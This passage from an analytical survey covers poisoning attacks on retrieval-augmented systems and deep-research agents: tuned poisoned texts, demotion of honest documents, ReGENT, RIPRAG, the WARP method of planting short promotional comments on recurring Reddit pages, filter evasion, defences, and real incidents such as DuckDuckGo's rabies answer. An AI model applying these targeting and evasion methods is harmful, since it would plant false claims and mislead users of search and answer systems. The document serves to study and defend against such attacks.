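Texts tuned with Joint-GCG had a retrieval rate of 96% on an unfamiliar retriever, slightly below the rate for untuned texts. Tuning on Contriever did raise the retrieval rate on BGE, by 17 percentage points. Two simpler tuning methods transferred about as well as Joint-GCG, with rates of 94–97% on Contriever and 84–86% on BGE. The texts therefore seem to transfer mostly because they are relevant to the question, which any competent retriever can detect. This would also explain why Zhong and colleagues' passages, which had no such relevance, almost never worked on a second retriever.

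Tuning for one language model transferred less well to others. It raised the success rate by 56–65 points on the model the attacker had tuned for, but by 10–14 points on the other small model and only 2% on GPT-4o.

Tuning can backfire if the system has a component the attacker doesn't know about. In *RIPRAG*, Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested Zou and colleagues' attack on a system that used Contriever followed by a reranker. With one poisoned text per question on Natural Questions and GLM4-9B as the language model, texts that copied the question succeeded 35% of the time, while texts tuned for Contriever succeeded only 28% of the time. The reranker may have given more weight to readable wording.

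### Hiding an honest document

The attacks above promote the attacker's own text. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead try to push an honest document out of the results. In the Willoughby example, this could remove the page that credits Greg Wise, leaving less to contradict the false claim.

The attacker doesn't know the user's question, the retriever or the other documents, can't query the system, and can only add about ten tokens to the end of the document. A language model first generates questions that the document might answer. Using a model the attacker runs, the method then searches for an ending that makes the document dissimilar to all of these questions. It also keeps changing the questions to bring them closer to the document again, so the ending has to work against more than the original set.

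Li and colleagues tested the altered documents on seven retrievers, using questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The largest effect was on Qwen1.5-7B, where the share of relevant documents in the top 50 fell from 44.2% to 37.5%. It fell by one to four percentage points on five other retrievers, and by less than half a point on Qwen3-Embedding. The attacker's own model was Qwen1.5-4B, a smaller version of the most affected retriever, so the attack probably works better when the attacker has a good guess about which retriever is in use.

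These effects are modest, but the attacker had no feedback from the target. Promoting a document this way is harder than demoting one. When Li and colleagues reversed the method to get a randomly chosen document retrieved for economics questions, its rate of appearing in the top 50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. Promotion requires moving a document towards particular questions, whereas moving it in almost any direction away from its subject makes it less relevant.

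Ten stray tokens at the end of a Wikipedia article would look like vandalism. A system that joins a thread's comments into one document, as Ask Astro did with GitHub issues, is an easier target because a stranger can add text to the end by posting a comment.

### Learning from the sources a system shows

An attacker who can't identify the retriever may be able to imitate it. *The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGENT, an attack for someone who can see a system's answers and which documents it retrieved, but not how it ranked them internally.

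To build the ReGENT attack, researchers first recorded the top three documents retrieved for 6,837 questions and trained a rough copy of the retriever on them. They then used only 20 samples to train the copy to distinguish documents that made the top three from similar ones that didn't. On factual questions, this second stage raised a measure of agreement with the real top three from 27% to 59%. ReGENT then replaced about 3–5% of the words in a document containing a false claim with synonyms, using the copy to estimate whether the document would be retrieved and the system's language model to check whether the answer drew on it.

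With one such document among 8.8 million passages, the system gave a wrong answer to 40–45% of factual questions, depending on the language model. In a much smaller collection, ReGENT changed the stance of answers on controversial topics 41–47% of the time.

Most of the benefit of feedback came from imitating the retriever well. ReGENT's success rate on factual questions fell from 45% to 21% without the second training stage, but only to 40% when it ignored the language model's response. Simply stating the false answer also succeeded 40% of the time, so ReGENT improved on the crudest attack by only five percentage points. The comparison is a little unfair to ReGENT, because Song and colleagues deliberately started from documents that ranked outside the top three.

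The experiment also gave the attacker more access than many systems would. Song and colleagues got the retrieved documents by asking the system to reproduce them, which an operator could forbid. They also submitted draft documents directly to the system's language model. An outsider could do this with a commercial model such as GPT-4o, but would have to know that the system uses it.

Thousands of questions from one account might attract attention. Song and colleagues consider it feasible to collect that many, and argue that an attacker who already has a good general retriever would need only a few samples from the target. An attacker can also use retrieval feedback to learn which existing pages a system returns often, and therefore where a planted comment would be most useful.

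### Learning from the answers alone

Lv and colleagues' own attack, RIPRAG, uses even less information from the target, only whether the system gave the false answer. They train a small language model to write poisoned texts, add its texts to the knowledge base, ask the target questions, and reward the model when an attack works. They report success rates up to 72 percentage points higher than earlier methods.

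The model learns little from yes-or-no results at first, when almost every attempt fails. Lv and colleagues therefore add a second reward for texts that share words with the question and contain the false answer. The attacker can calculate this reward without the target system, so even this attack depends partly on offline scoring. The attacker must also keep adding new texts and see the results promptly. On a community website, moderators could notice the long series of failed attempts.

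Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, use feedback to improve general tactics instead of individual texts. They target search agents, which look up several pieces of information to answer one question. The attacker keeps a pool of up to ten tactics for writing forged pages, and a language model revises them by comparing successful and failed attacks. The agent's instructions describe the attacker's current tactics. The contest ran for three rounds, with five language models and three sets of questions.

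Even when the agent had an up-to-date warning, the evolving attack disrupted 60.5–64.9% of answers on average. AuthChain, an attack with fixed tactics, disrupted 37.5% when the agent had a similar warning. An answer counts as disrupted if the agent accepts the forged evidence, or if it finds a contradiction it can't resolve and refuses to answer. In the third round, the agent accepted the evolving attack's evidence about 17% of the time on average and refused to answer about 48% of the time. It accepted AuthChain's evidence about 24% of the time. The evolving attack was therefore much better at preventing an answer but worse at planting a false one, so it is more suitable for suppressing information, such as a product recall, than for changing a fact, such as who played Willoughby.

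Adapting to each new warning also brought only small gains, with new tactics recovering 2.4 percentage points in one round and 4.7 in the next. The attacker in these experiments could read the agent's full reasoning and insert forged pages directly into the search results. Someone posting on the real web would have far less to learn from and might never get the page into the results.

### The subject of the collection and the use of keywords

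A text that scores well offline can still fail because of the documents around it. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran the same kind of attack on a computer security forum with 67,941 documents and on a collection of 96,561 Wikipedia articles. Each attack plants two texts, one mostly ordinary and one with harmful instructions, such as how to switch off a company's login checks. Thornton tests targeting precision almost directly, counting an attack as successful only if the retriever returns both texts for the target question and returns them for no more than 30% of harmless questions.

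In a pilot with nine attacks on each collection, the forum's retriever returned both texts in four cases, but only one of those attacks also passed the second test. On Wikipedia, all nine attacks were retrieved for the target question, but none passed the second test. A further 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles gave the same result. Thornton's explanation is that security terms are rare in an encyclopedia, so the planted texts competed with few genuine articles and appeared even for harmless questions that touched on security. On the forum, many genuine posts covered the same topics, which made the planted texts harder to get retrieved but also kept them out of unrelated answers.

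The poisoned texts were also harder to detect on the forum. Thornton measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of poisoned texts a filter catches with the share of flagged texts that are actually poisoned. A filter that looked for unusual keywords scored 0.40 on Wikipedia but 0.01 on the forum, where words like "bypass" are normal. A filter tested on Wikipedia may therefore not work on a specialist knowledge base.

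Thornton then tested hybrid search, which combines the two kinds of score:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d) = \alpha\,\hat{v}(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,d)$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the embedding score and $\hat{b}$ the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose a poisoned text has an embedding score of 0.95 and a BM25 score of 0.2, while a legitimate passage scores 0.8 and 0.7. The poisoned text ranks higher on embeddings alone, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ the legitimate passage ranks higher, by 0.75 to 0.575.

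With embedding search alone, the forum's retriever returned both planted texts in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). With hybrid search, it never returned both, at any of the three weightings tested. But those texts had been tuned only for embeddings. When Thornton tuned the texts in 25 new attacks for both of the scores that hybrid search combines, the retriever returned both texts every time, and in 20–44% of the attacks the texts also stayed out of enough harmless answers for the attack to count as successful.

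Thornton compares the 20–44% with the original 38% and concludes that hybrid search still makes attacks significantly harder, but the two figures measure different things. The 38% is the rate for retrieval alone, and only 6% of the original attacks met both requirements. On either measure, the attacks tuned for both scores did better against hybrid search than the original attacks did against embeddings alone. However, the tuned attacks were tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents, which may have made retrieval easier, so the results don't show how much hybrid search still protects against an attacker who expects it.

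Hybrid search may also do little against the simplest attack, which is to copy the question into the text, because the copied words give the text a high keyword score. ReGENT, which favours words from the question when choosing synonyms, succeeded more than 40% of the time against a system combining BM25 with embeddings. Hybrid search seems most useful against texts that rely on odd wording to exploit an embedding model.

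### What secrecy can protect

Keeping the embedding model secret has no downside for honest users, and it should stop many broad attacks, such as Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacks on whole topics, which need a copy of the retriever.

Keeping the retriever secret offers much less protection against an attack on one known question. Lv and colleagues replaced their simple retriever with a more complex one with two embedding models and a reranker. On Natural Questions, this reduced the success rate of copying the question by zero to seven percentage points, depending on the language model. The retriever may not stay secret either, since many operators choose from the same public models, and ReGENT shows that an attacker can learn to imitate a retriever from its results.

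Hiding citations might have a larger effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that systems often cite their sources, and their attack uses the real retrieved passages to tune its text. When they replaced these passages with invented ones, the attack's success rate with Llama-3-8B fell from 94% to 62% on Contriever and from 87% to 41% on BGE. Untuned texts achieved 51% and 31%, so the replacement removed about 74% of the benefit of tuning on Contriever and 82% on BGE. These figures overstate the protection for a system that uses public sources, because an attacker can often find the competing passages by searching Wikipedia or the forum directly. The attacker can also tell that the system retrieved the planted text if an answer repeats a detail found only there.

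Hiding citations also takes away the user's best means of noticing an attack. In the Copilot example, Eve's first false report failed because the assistant also linked to her manager's report. A reader who can see that the claim about Hugh Grant comes from a week-old forum account has a reason to doubt it. Citations can mislead, as Guo's experiments with citation laundering show, but without them a user can't check the source. None of these studies measures how often people follow citations or how many false answers they catch that way, so there is no good estimate of how many more they would miss if citations were hidden.

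A system that retrieves ten passages can cite only the two that support its answer and refuse requests to list the other eight. This would deny ReGENT part of the data it uses to imitate the retriever, while users could still check the claims they read. The system's operator can also limit repeated questions and look for accounts that keep asking about a newly added page. These measures would slow an attacker who needs feedback from the system, but they wouldn't affect one who copies the question into a single plausible comment and never tests it.

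## How one edited community page can affect many answers

Copying the question into a comment works best when the attacker knows what the system will search for. Deep-research agents make this harder to predict. Such an agent uses language models to split a question into smaller ones, runs a series of web searches, chooses what to look up next from what it has read, and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer one under the name Deep Research, and STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink are open-source examples. The agent words its searches differently from run to run, so an attacker can't copy the wording in advance. Running many searches also seems to offer protection, because accurate sources should outweigh a single false comment.

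Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that although agents' searches vary, on many subjects they keep returning the same few pages. Some of these are Reddit threads or other pages that anyone can add to. An attacker who finds such a page can add a sentence to it and wait for agents to fetch it. The team calls this attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

Running more searches can even help the attacker. Suppose each search has a 10% chance of returning the edited page. A system that searches once will fetch the page 10% of the time. If an agent runs twelve searches and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them returns the page is

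$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{12} \approx 0.72$$

Searches about the same question tend to be similar, so the real increase would be smaller. But each additional search can raise the chance of fetching the page and can't lower it.

### Recurrence

To find the most useful page to edit, an attacker needs to know how often an agent retrieves each one. Zhang and colleagues define the recurrence of a page $u$ as

$$\rho(u) = \frac{|\{q \in Q : u \in R(q)\}|}{|Q|}$$

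where $Q$ is a set of related questions, $R(q)$ is the set of web addresses that the agent retrieves for question $q$, and the upright bars count the members of a set. Recurrence is therefore the share of the questions for which the agent retrieves the page.

Suppose an attacker wants to promote a roadside assistance company and tries five related questions on an agent:

| Page | Questions for which the agent retrieves it | Recurrence |
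|---|---|---|
| Thread A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.8 |
| Thread B | 1, 2, 4 | 0.6 |
| Thread C | 3 | 0.2 |

If the attacker can edit only one page, Thread A is the best choice. Thread C is the best second choice despite its low recurrence, because it covers the one question that Thread A misses, while Thread B adds no new questions.

High recurrence doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. The agent may cut off a long page before the planted text, or read the text and leave it out of the report.

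### The same pages for many questions

Zhang and colleagues measured recurrence using 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling Amazon Prime, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and which cryptocurrency to buy. They chose topics where they expected agents to rely on user-generated content (UGC) and where manipulation could do harm. They say the questions don't represent web searches in general.

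The questions within a topic are also very similar. The researchers started from short queries like "best antivirus software 2026" and had GPT-5.1 reword each one ten times. More than half of the topics consist of a single query and its rewordings. These topics are much narrower than Ben-Tov and Sharif's, which covered any question about a subject such as Harry Potter, so it is less surprising that the same pages kept coming up.

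| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| UGC share of retrieved addresses | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| UGC pages retrieved for at least two questions in a topic | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Topics with at least one such page | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

More than half of the UGC addresses for each agent came from Reddit. The true UGC share is probably higher than the table shows, because Zhang and colleagues counted only eight platforms. They left out Xfinity's customer forum and Yelp, both of which are cited in their sample reports.

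Two questions is a low threshold for calling a page recurring. The topic of cancelling Xfinity internet service has 33 questions, so a page could qualify with a recurrence of only 0.06. But some pages came up far more often. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic, a recurrence of 1. The agents read only the text on YouTube pages, such as titles, descriptions and any comments, so an attacker wouldn't need to make a video.

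Recurring UGC pages were most common for questions about cancelling services. STORM had 48 for Xfinity and 36 for Amazon, but only one for weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' websites dominate the results for supplements. Xfinity also has the most questions, which gives pages more chances to recur, but Amazon and weight-loss supplements have 22 questions each, so the number of questions can't explain the difference between those two.

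An attacker who studies one agent can learn something about which pages other agents find. Of the 54 pages that recurred in Co-STORM's searches, 37 also recurred in STORM's. Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink all used Google results through the same service, so the overlap might be smaller for an agent with a different search engine.

### Citations in commercial agents

Outsiders can't see which pages OpenAI's and Google's agents retrieve, only which ones they cite. On the same 176 questions, user-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157) but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (3 of 748). For the three open-source agents, the share ranged from 16.9% to 18.9%.

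OpenAI's agent cites about four sources per report, compared with Gemini's 29, but this doesn't explain the gap in UGC citations. If UGC made up the same share of its citations as it does of Gemini's, the agent would have cited about 90 UGC pages. It may retrieve fewer UGC pages, discard more of them, or use them without citing them. The last possibility matters most for security, because a model can adopt a claim from a page it doesn't cite.

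Other evidence suggests that Google's AI products cite community platforms more than OpenAI's do. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited Facebook for 10% of queries, Quora for 8% and Reddit for 7%, while OpenAI's search system didn't feature these platforms prominently. But the OpenAI system cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries, compared with 28% for AI Overviews. Wikipedia is one of Zhang and colleagues' eight UGC platforms, so their 0.4% figure can't be assumed to hold across OpenAI's products. It may be low partly because Wikipedia has little information about cancelling a subscription or finding brunch. Zhang and colleagues also cite an industry analysis that ranks Reddit as the most cited site across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity.

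Gemini also reused sources, citing 102 UGC pages for at least two questions in the same topic, including a video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited 19 times. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini is vulnerable to their attack. It shows that an attacker could find promising pages by reading Gemini's reports, but the researchers couldn't test whether Gemini would repeat a comment added to one of those pages.

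### Altering search results in transit

The researchers simulated edits to web pages without changing the live web. They built GEOSTORM, a program that sits between an open-source agent and its search service. When the search returns a target page, GEOSTORM adds the planted text to that page's entry before passing the results to the agent. Otherwise, it passes the results on unchanged. Posting false recommendations on Reddit would have been the most direct test, but the researchers considered this unethical because real people might read them.

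For each topic, GPT-4o-mini wrote a passage promoting an invented company or product, then shortened it to about 13 words. One shortened passage reads: "For the best Mexican food near Austin, choose Sol Azteca for authentic cuisine." GEOSTORM attached this to the search result for a thread in a Reddit community about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report still praised Matt's El Rancho, a real restaurant, but it also called Sol Azteca highly recommended and cited the thread.

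The main experiment altered search snippets, the extracts of about 25 words that a search engine shows for each result. The open-source agents normally get only these snippets from Reddit, because it blocks their simple requests for full pages. Short snippets help the attacker because the 13 planted words make up about a third of the altered text.

GEOSTORM put the planted text in the snippet every time, whereas on the live web the search engine chooses which words to show and might leave out a new comment in a long thread. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a later benchmark, treats this as a separate point of failure, since an attack page can appear in search results without its relevant content reaching the model. Zhang and colleagues' exposure rates are therefore better understood as how often the page appeared. The planted text would probably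 appear less often.

The way the target pages were chosen also favours the attacker. In the attack as described, the attacker finds recurring pages with an ordinary search engine. In the experiment, the target was the most frequent user-generated page in each agent's own logs for the same topic. An attacker could get such logs by running an open-source agent, but would have to rely on visible citations for a commercial one.

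### Exposure, citation and mention

Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the altered text was returned to the agent (exposure), whether the report cited the page (citation), and whether the report named the invented company or product (mention). A report can cite the thread for something else and never mention Sol Azteca. With about 13 words added to one page, the results were:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
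|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, given exposure | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the first and third, apart from rounding. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307.

The paper's abstract misleadingly says that the reports cited the planted content in 38–51% of cases. That range is the share of reports that named the invented item when the system had encountered the planted content. Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the page and 22–37% named the invented item. The 22–37% range better indicates how often a user would see the promotion, and it is still high for one short comment. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the abstract's description.

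Adding the text to the three most frequent pages instead of one raised the overall mention rate to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink. Exposure rose by only about six percentage points for Co-STORM but by 21 for OmniThink. Some of the three pages may have covered the same questions, as Threads A and B do in the example.

They also simulated an attacker who posts throughout a Reddit community, or subreddit. This worked best on STORM, where 51% of reports named the item. With OmniThink, exposure reached 86% but only 20% of reports named the item, slightly fewer than when the attacker had altered a single page. Spreading a comment widely therefore doesn't always help, and it gives moderators more to notice.

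In another test, the agents received full Reddit threads, with a passage of about 130 words added to the end of three threads per topic. The passage made up 0.5–3.9% of the retrieved text. Among runs exposed to the passage, reports mentioned the invented item in 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. Over all runs, the rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%, respectively. The abstract describes this as poisoning an entire subreddit, but the test altered only those threads.

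With full threads, the mention rate given exposure was 9–12 percentage points lower than in the attack on three snippets. Zhang and colleagues find that full threads dilute the planted text only modestly, but they compare them with the attack on one snippet, which is a less fair comparison. The end of a thread is also the worst position for the attacker, because an early comment, or one with many votes, would be less likely to be cut off.

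### Why the agents differ

Co-STORM was the easiest agent to influence once it had retrieved the page. It simulates a conversation among several agents, stores the material they cite in notes, and later writes the report from those notes. With search snippets, it added everything it retrieved to the notes without checking the content, so it cited the page 100% of the time when it retrieved it.

STORM simulates interviews from three perspectives, with three rounds of questions each, and combines them into a report. Some simulated interviewers used the planted text and others did not. But STORM retrieves the most pages, so it encountered the planted text most often and named the invented item more often overall than Co-STORM did.

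OmniThink splits the text it collects into chunks of about 1,000 characters and uses cosine similarity to select the three most relevant to each section of the report. This selection excluded some of the planted text, but an attacker might get past it by matching the text more closely to likely section headings.

The length of the text matters too. On the Xfinity questions, eight words were usually enough for a citation but rarely for a mention, perhaps because they gave the model too little to base a recommendation on. With about 21 words, Co-STORM named the invented service, CancelEase, in every exposed run, and STORM did so in 89%. OmniThink's mention rate stayed between 25% and 50% at every length, since a longer text doesn't help if OmniThink leaves out the chunk containing it.

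Triedman, one of the three researchers, says in 404 Media's article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that a short text is especially convincing to a language model when it closely resembles the query. This fits the finding that poisoned passages work better when they open with the target question. However, his team's experiments varied the length of the text, not its resemblance to the question, so they don't test his explanation directly.

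The results are also unstable. In the length test, Co-STORM mentioned CancelEase in 72% of exposed runs at about 13 words, compared with 41% in the main experiment, which used the same topic and about the same number of words. Each percentage is based on only about 18 runs, so small differences between agents or topics may be due to chance.

### Why topics differ

Exposure depends on whether search results for a topic include pages that the public can edit. It was high for Xfinity, dating apps and brunch, which people discuss at length on Reddit. The two supplement topics, building muscle and losing weight, had almost no exposure because few pages of user-generated content recurred in the results. In five of the six combinations of agent and supplement topic, no search returned the altered text, so it could not influence a report.

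The effect of the planted text also varied. When exposed to it, Co-STORM named an invented alternative to the motoring organisation AAA 67% of the time, and STORM named it every time. For an invented cryptocurrency called BananaCoin, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is less likely to accept an unknown cryptocurrency than an unknown roadside assistance company. Another possible reason is that a cryptocurrency report can draw on published market values, and BananaCoin had none.

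After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of a supplements community recognised that attackers were targeting their community. This led Zhang and colleagues to run a further test. They collected 460 questions from posts on supplement subreddits, keeping those about substances with little good evidence behind them. In a planted snippet of about 15 words, the writer called the substance disappointing and reported switching to another, which the researchers had invented.

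Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), put it in its notes for 97, and named the invented substance in 46 reports (10%). It retrieved the text much less often than for most of the earlier topics because the questions were more varied. When it did retrieve the text, it named the substance 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment, so the overall rate fell almost entirely because retrieval was less frequent. These figures probably give a more realistic estimate of one planted text's effect across the questions people ask about a whole subject.

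Exposure was higher here than in the two earlier supplement topics, where it was near zero, perhaps because those topics were muscle and weight loss, which official and commercial sites cover thoroughly. The 460 questions were about substances that such sites may barely mention. The questions also came from Reddit posts, which makes searches more likely to return Reddit threads, possibly including the original post. Exposure might be lower for people who had never posted there.

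Zhang and colleagues describe the 10% as reports that recommended the invented substance, but their measure only detects its name. In their published example, the report says that some users switched to the substance and had better results. This isn't quite a recommendation, but it presents one planted sentence as the experience of several people, which could be just as persuasive.

### Blocking pages and filtering text

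The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking the eight platforms in Co-STORM and repeating all 176 questions. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages.

| | Normal | UGC blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations per report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
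| Diversity of sources (0–1) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Blocking lowered the quality and diversity scores only slightly, but the abstract says that it degrades the quality of reports. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scores are insensitive to the loss, because the quality score mainly reflects how well the model writes and the diversity score doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about first-hand advice. This criticism is reasonable, since the quality score comes from another language model that rates coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, none of which tests whether a recommended restaurant is any good. But it also means that the experiment doesn't show whether blocking makes the reports less useful. To find out, people who know Austin's restaurants would have to compare reports written with and without blocking.

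Blocking also has gaps. A list of eight platforms doesn't cover Xfinity's customer forum, where an attacker could post instead.

A system could also ask a language model to check each search result for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only the UGC results would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every result would add 33–61%. An increase of 7–11% seems acceptable for a system that already runs dozens of steps per question, though they describe the overhead as significant. They don't report how many planted texts the check would catch, which matters more than the number of added calls.

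They tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's wording is, which Zhong and colleagues had used to identify their own gibberish passages. In a comparison of 300 altered and 300 ordinary snippets, the altered ones were on average more fluent, so a filter that removes improbable text would make matters worse by removing mostly real people's comments.

Reversing the filter so that it treats fluent text as suspicious would not help much. The best of three detection methods the researchers tested reached an AUROC of 0.675. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned snippet a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker could also make the text less fluent by adding a few spelling mistakes.

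Zhang and colleagues tried to detect manipulation in the finished reports. They compared each successfully poisoned report with the one the same agent wrote for the same question without an attack. The average cosine similarity was 0.86–0.89, higher than the 0.72–0.80 between clean reports on the same topic. They conclude that poisoned reports are at least as plausible as clean ones.

This comparison isn't very informative, because the clean reports compared with one another answered different questions. Two reports on the same question will be more alike, whether or not one is poisoned. A better baseline would be two clean reports from separate runs of the same question. The general conclusion is still plausible, since a report that adds one restaurant to a list will still score as nearly identical to the original on a measure of overall similarity.

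### From the simulation to commercial agents

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to write their reports. Stronger models often resist false factual claims better, as Zhurekbay and colleagues found. It is less clear that they would resist promotions, because their training wouldn't include whether a new restaurant in Austin is good. A capable agent might search for Sol Azteca, find no other trace of it, and treat the promotion as suspect. But a real company would have a website and perhaps some genuine reviews, so this check would help less outside the experiment.

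Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 simulated research tasks, and their results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues'. Planted commands and ordinary promotional text written with generative engine optimization techniques had almost no effect. An attack they call agenda seeding worked better. The attacker invents a criterion for comparing products, and the agent adopts it in its research. For example, a page might claim that experts judge roadside assistance companies by a "dispatch reliability score", on which the attacker's company ranks first. Agenda seeding made the attacker's product the report's top pick in 16–28% of cases.

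The two studies may disagree less than it appears. Luo and colleagues' result concerns top picks, whereas Zhang and colleagues count any mention. Sol Azteca, for instance, was one of several suggestions in the Austin report. Zhang and colleagues also attach their text to pages they already know the agent retrieves. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to assume a 13-word advertisement would work equally well on every agent.

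According to Luo and colleagues' survey, none of the 34 main studies in the field tested poisoning on commercial products from start to finish. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) come closer in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They invented a concept that didn't exist anywhere on the web, posted about it on public platforms that AI search products often cite, and monitored ten of those products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's. Within seven days, eight of the ten had cited the posts. The delay ranged from 24 hours to more than five days, which gives some idea of how long a planted text would have to survive moderation.

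They also found that platform choice mattered more than the number of posts. In five pairs of topics, an article on a platform that the AI product often cited appeared in its answers sooner than matching articles elsewhere. The best result on a less favoured platform took 20 posts, and a self-hosted WordPress site had no citations within a week even after 40. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that an attacker should start from the sources a system already uses.

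However, Liu and colleagues published new articles instead of adding comments to pages that the products already retrieved. An invented concept also has no competition, whereas a comment about Sol Azteca competes with everything else people have written about Mexican food in Austin. Liu and colleagues explicitly don't claim reliable control over arbitrary answers or recommendations.

Neither study shows how long a promotional comment would last on a busy, well-moderated Reddit thread. Zhang and colleagues simulated comments that were always present, and they list moderation as a limitation. They also didn't measure how search results change over time, so a thread that recurs in results today might not next month. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years. Zhang, the lead researcher, told the same outlet that moderators would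 find it hard to tell planted recommendations from real ones, since people do post about restaurants they like.

If half of all planted comments disappeared before any agent read them, and survival were unrelated to the other steps, the 22–37% mention rate would fall to 11–19%. It would fall further if search snippets often left the comment out. An attacker could make up some of the loss by posting again, but might draw attention. The simulation therefore models well what happens after an agent receives the planted text, but its estimate of how often agents would receive it on the live web is much less certain.

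## Manipulation reported in deployed systems

In the reports about commercial products, unlike in the simulations, the planted text had to stay up on the live web and a real system had to find it. Some of the texts were on community pages, some were on websites their authors owned, and one set was on a server that accepts uploads. Only the texts on community pages and the upload server exploited a contribution feature. An author's own website has no moderators, so success there shows little about how well a planted comment would do.

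### Community pages

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, suggested putting glue on pizza, based on a Reddit joke. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* lists other bad answers from the feature, including advice to eat one rock a day. Google responded that such answers were isolated incidents. The Reddit joke wasn't an attack, but the case shows that one forum comment could end up in an answer without any step in the process detecting that it was a joke.

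In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The community has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators accused companies that sell these products of secretly posting promotional material for chatbots to pick up. The moderators called this AEO (answer engine optimization), another name for GEO. Their complaint is evidence that companies tried to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show that they succeeded, because moderators can't see what chatbots do with the posts.

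The new rule bans standalone posts on the two subjects and moves discussion to weekly megathreads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). This probably also makes targeting harder, because a vendor can no longer start a thread whose title matches the question it wants to influence, and a comment in a megathread appears on the same page as many unrelated ones. Honest members can no longer start their own threads on these subjects either.

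Moderators of r/SkincareAddiction have a similar problem with brands that secretly promote themselves, and ban them. The promotional posts are often open-ended questions like those a user might ask a chatbot. This resembles the researchers' method of copying the target question into a poisoned text.

Some firms sell such posts. 404 Media mentions RedRover, which advertises brand placements on Reddit. The outlet doubts that volunteer moderators and Wikipedia editors can protect their sites in the long run. Wikipedia's editors have taken steps to keep AI-generated text off the site, but these wouldn't stop someone from writing a false sentence by hand.

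### The rabies story on DuckDuckGo

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to searches, claimed that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The story began on r/poisonai, a Reddit community where members post absurd claims hoping that AI models will repeat them. The community started in January and had about 45,000 subscribers by June, according to the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. One of its favourite jokes was that Vance had died of rabies. WKNA49, a website that looked like a local broadcaster's, published a longer version as news, saying that Trump had died on 7 June after letting Vance bite him to gain superpowers.

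The answer from DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News story, according to *Incident 1644* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. Press reports drew attention to the answer. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. The company corrected the answer and planned updates.

Accounts differ on where the system found the claim. Tom's Guide names Reddit as the source, whereas the incident record lists WKNA49. If the record is right, the Reddit users supplied the story, but the system retrieved the text from a separate website, so deleting r/poisonai wouldn't have removed that page.

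The question may have made the attack easier. In the screenshot that circulated, the user had asked when Trump died of rabies. Reliable news sites had no reason to publish an answer, so the false article had little competition. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the claim also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. That would be more serious, because someone might ask this to check a rumour.

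Search Assist links to its sources, so a user could have noticed that the ABC story had nothing to do with Trump. However, users may rarely check these links. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* cites a study in which only 8% of people double-checked facts in AI-generated search answers.

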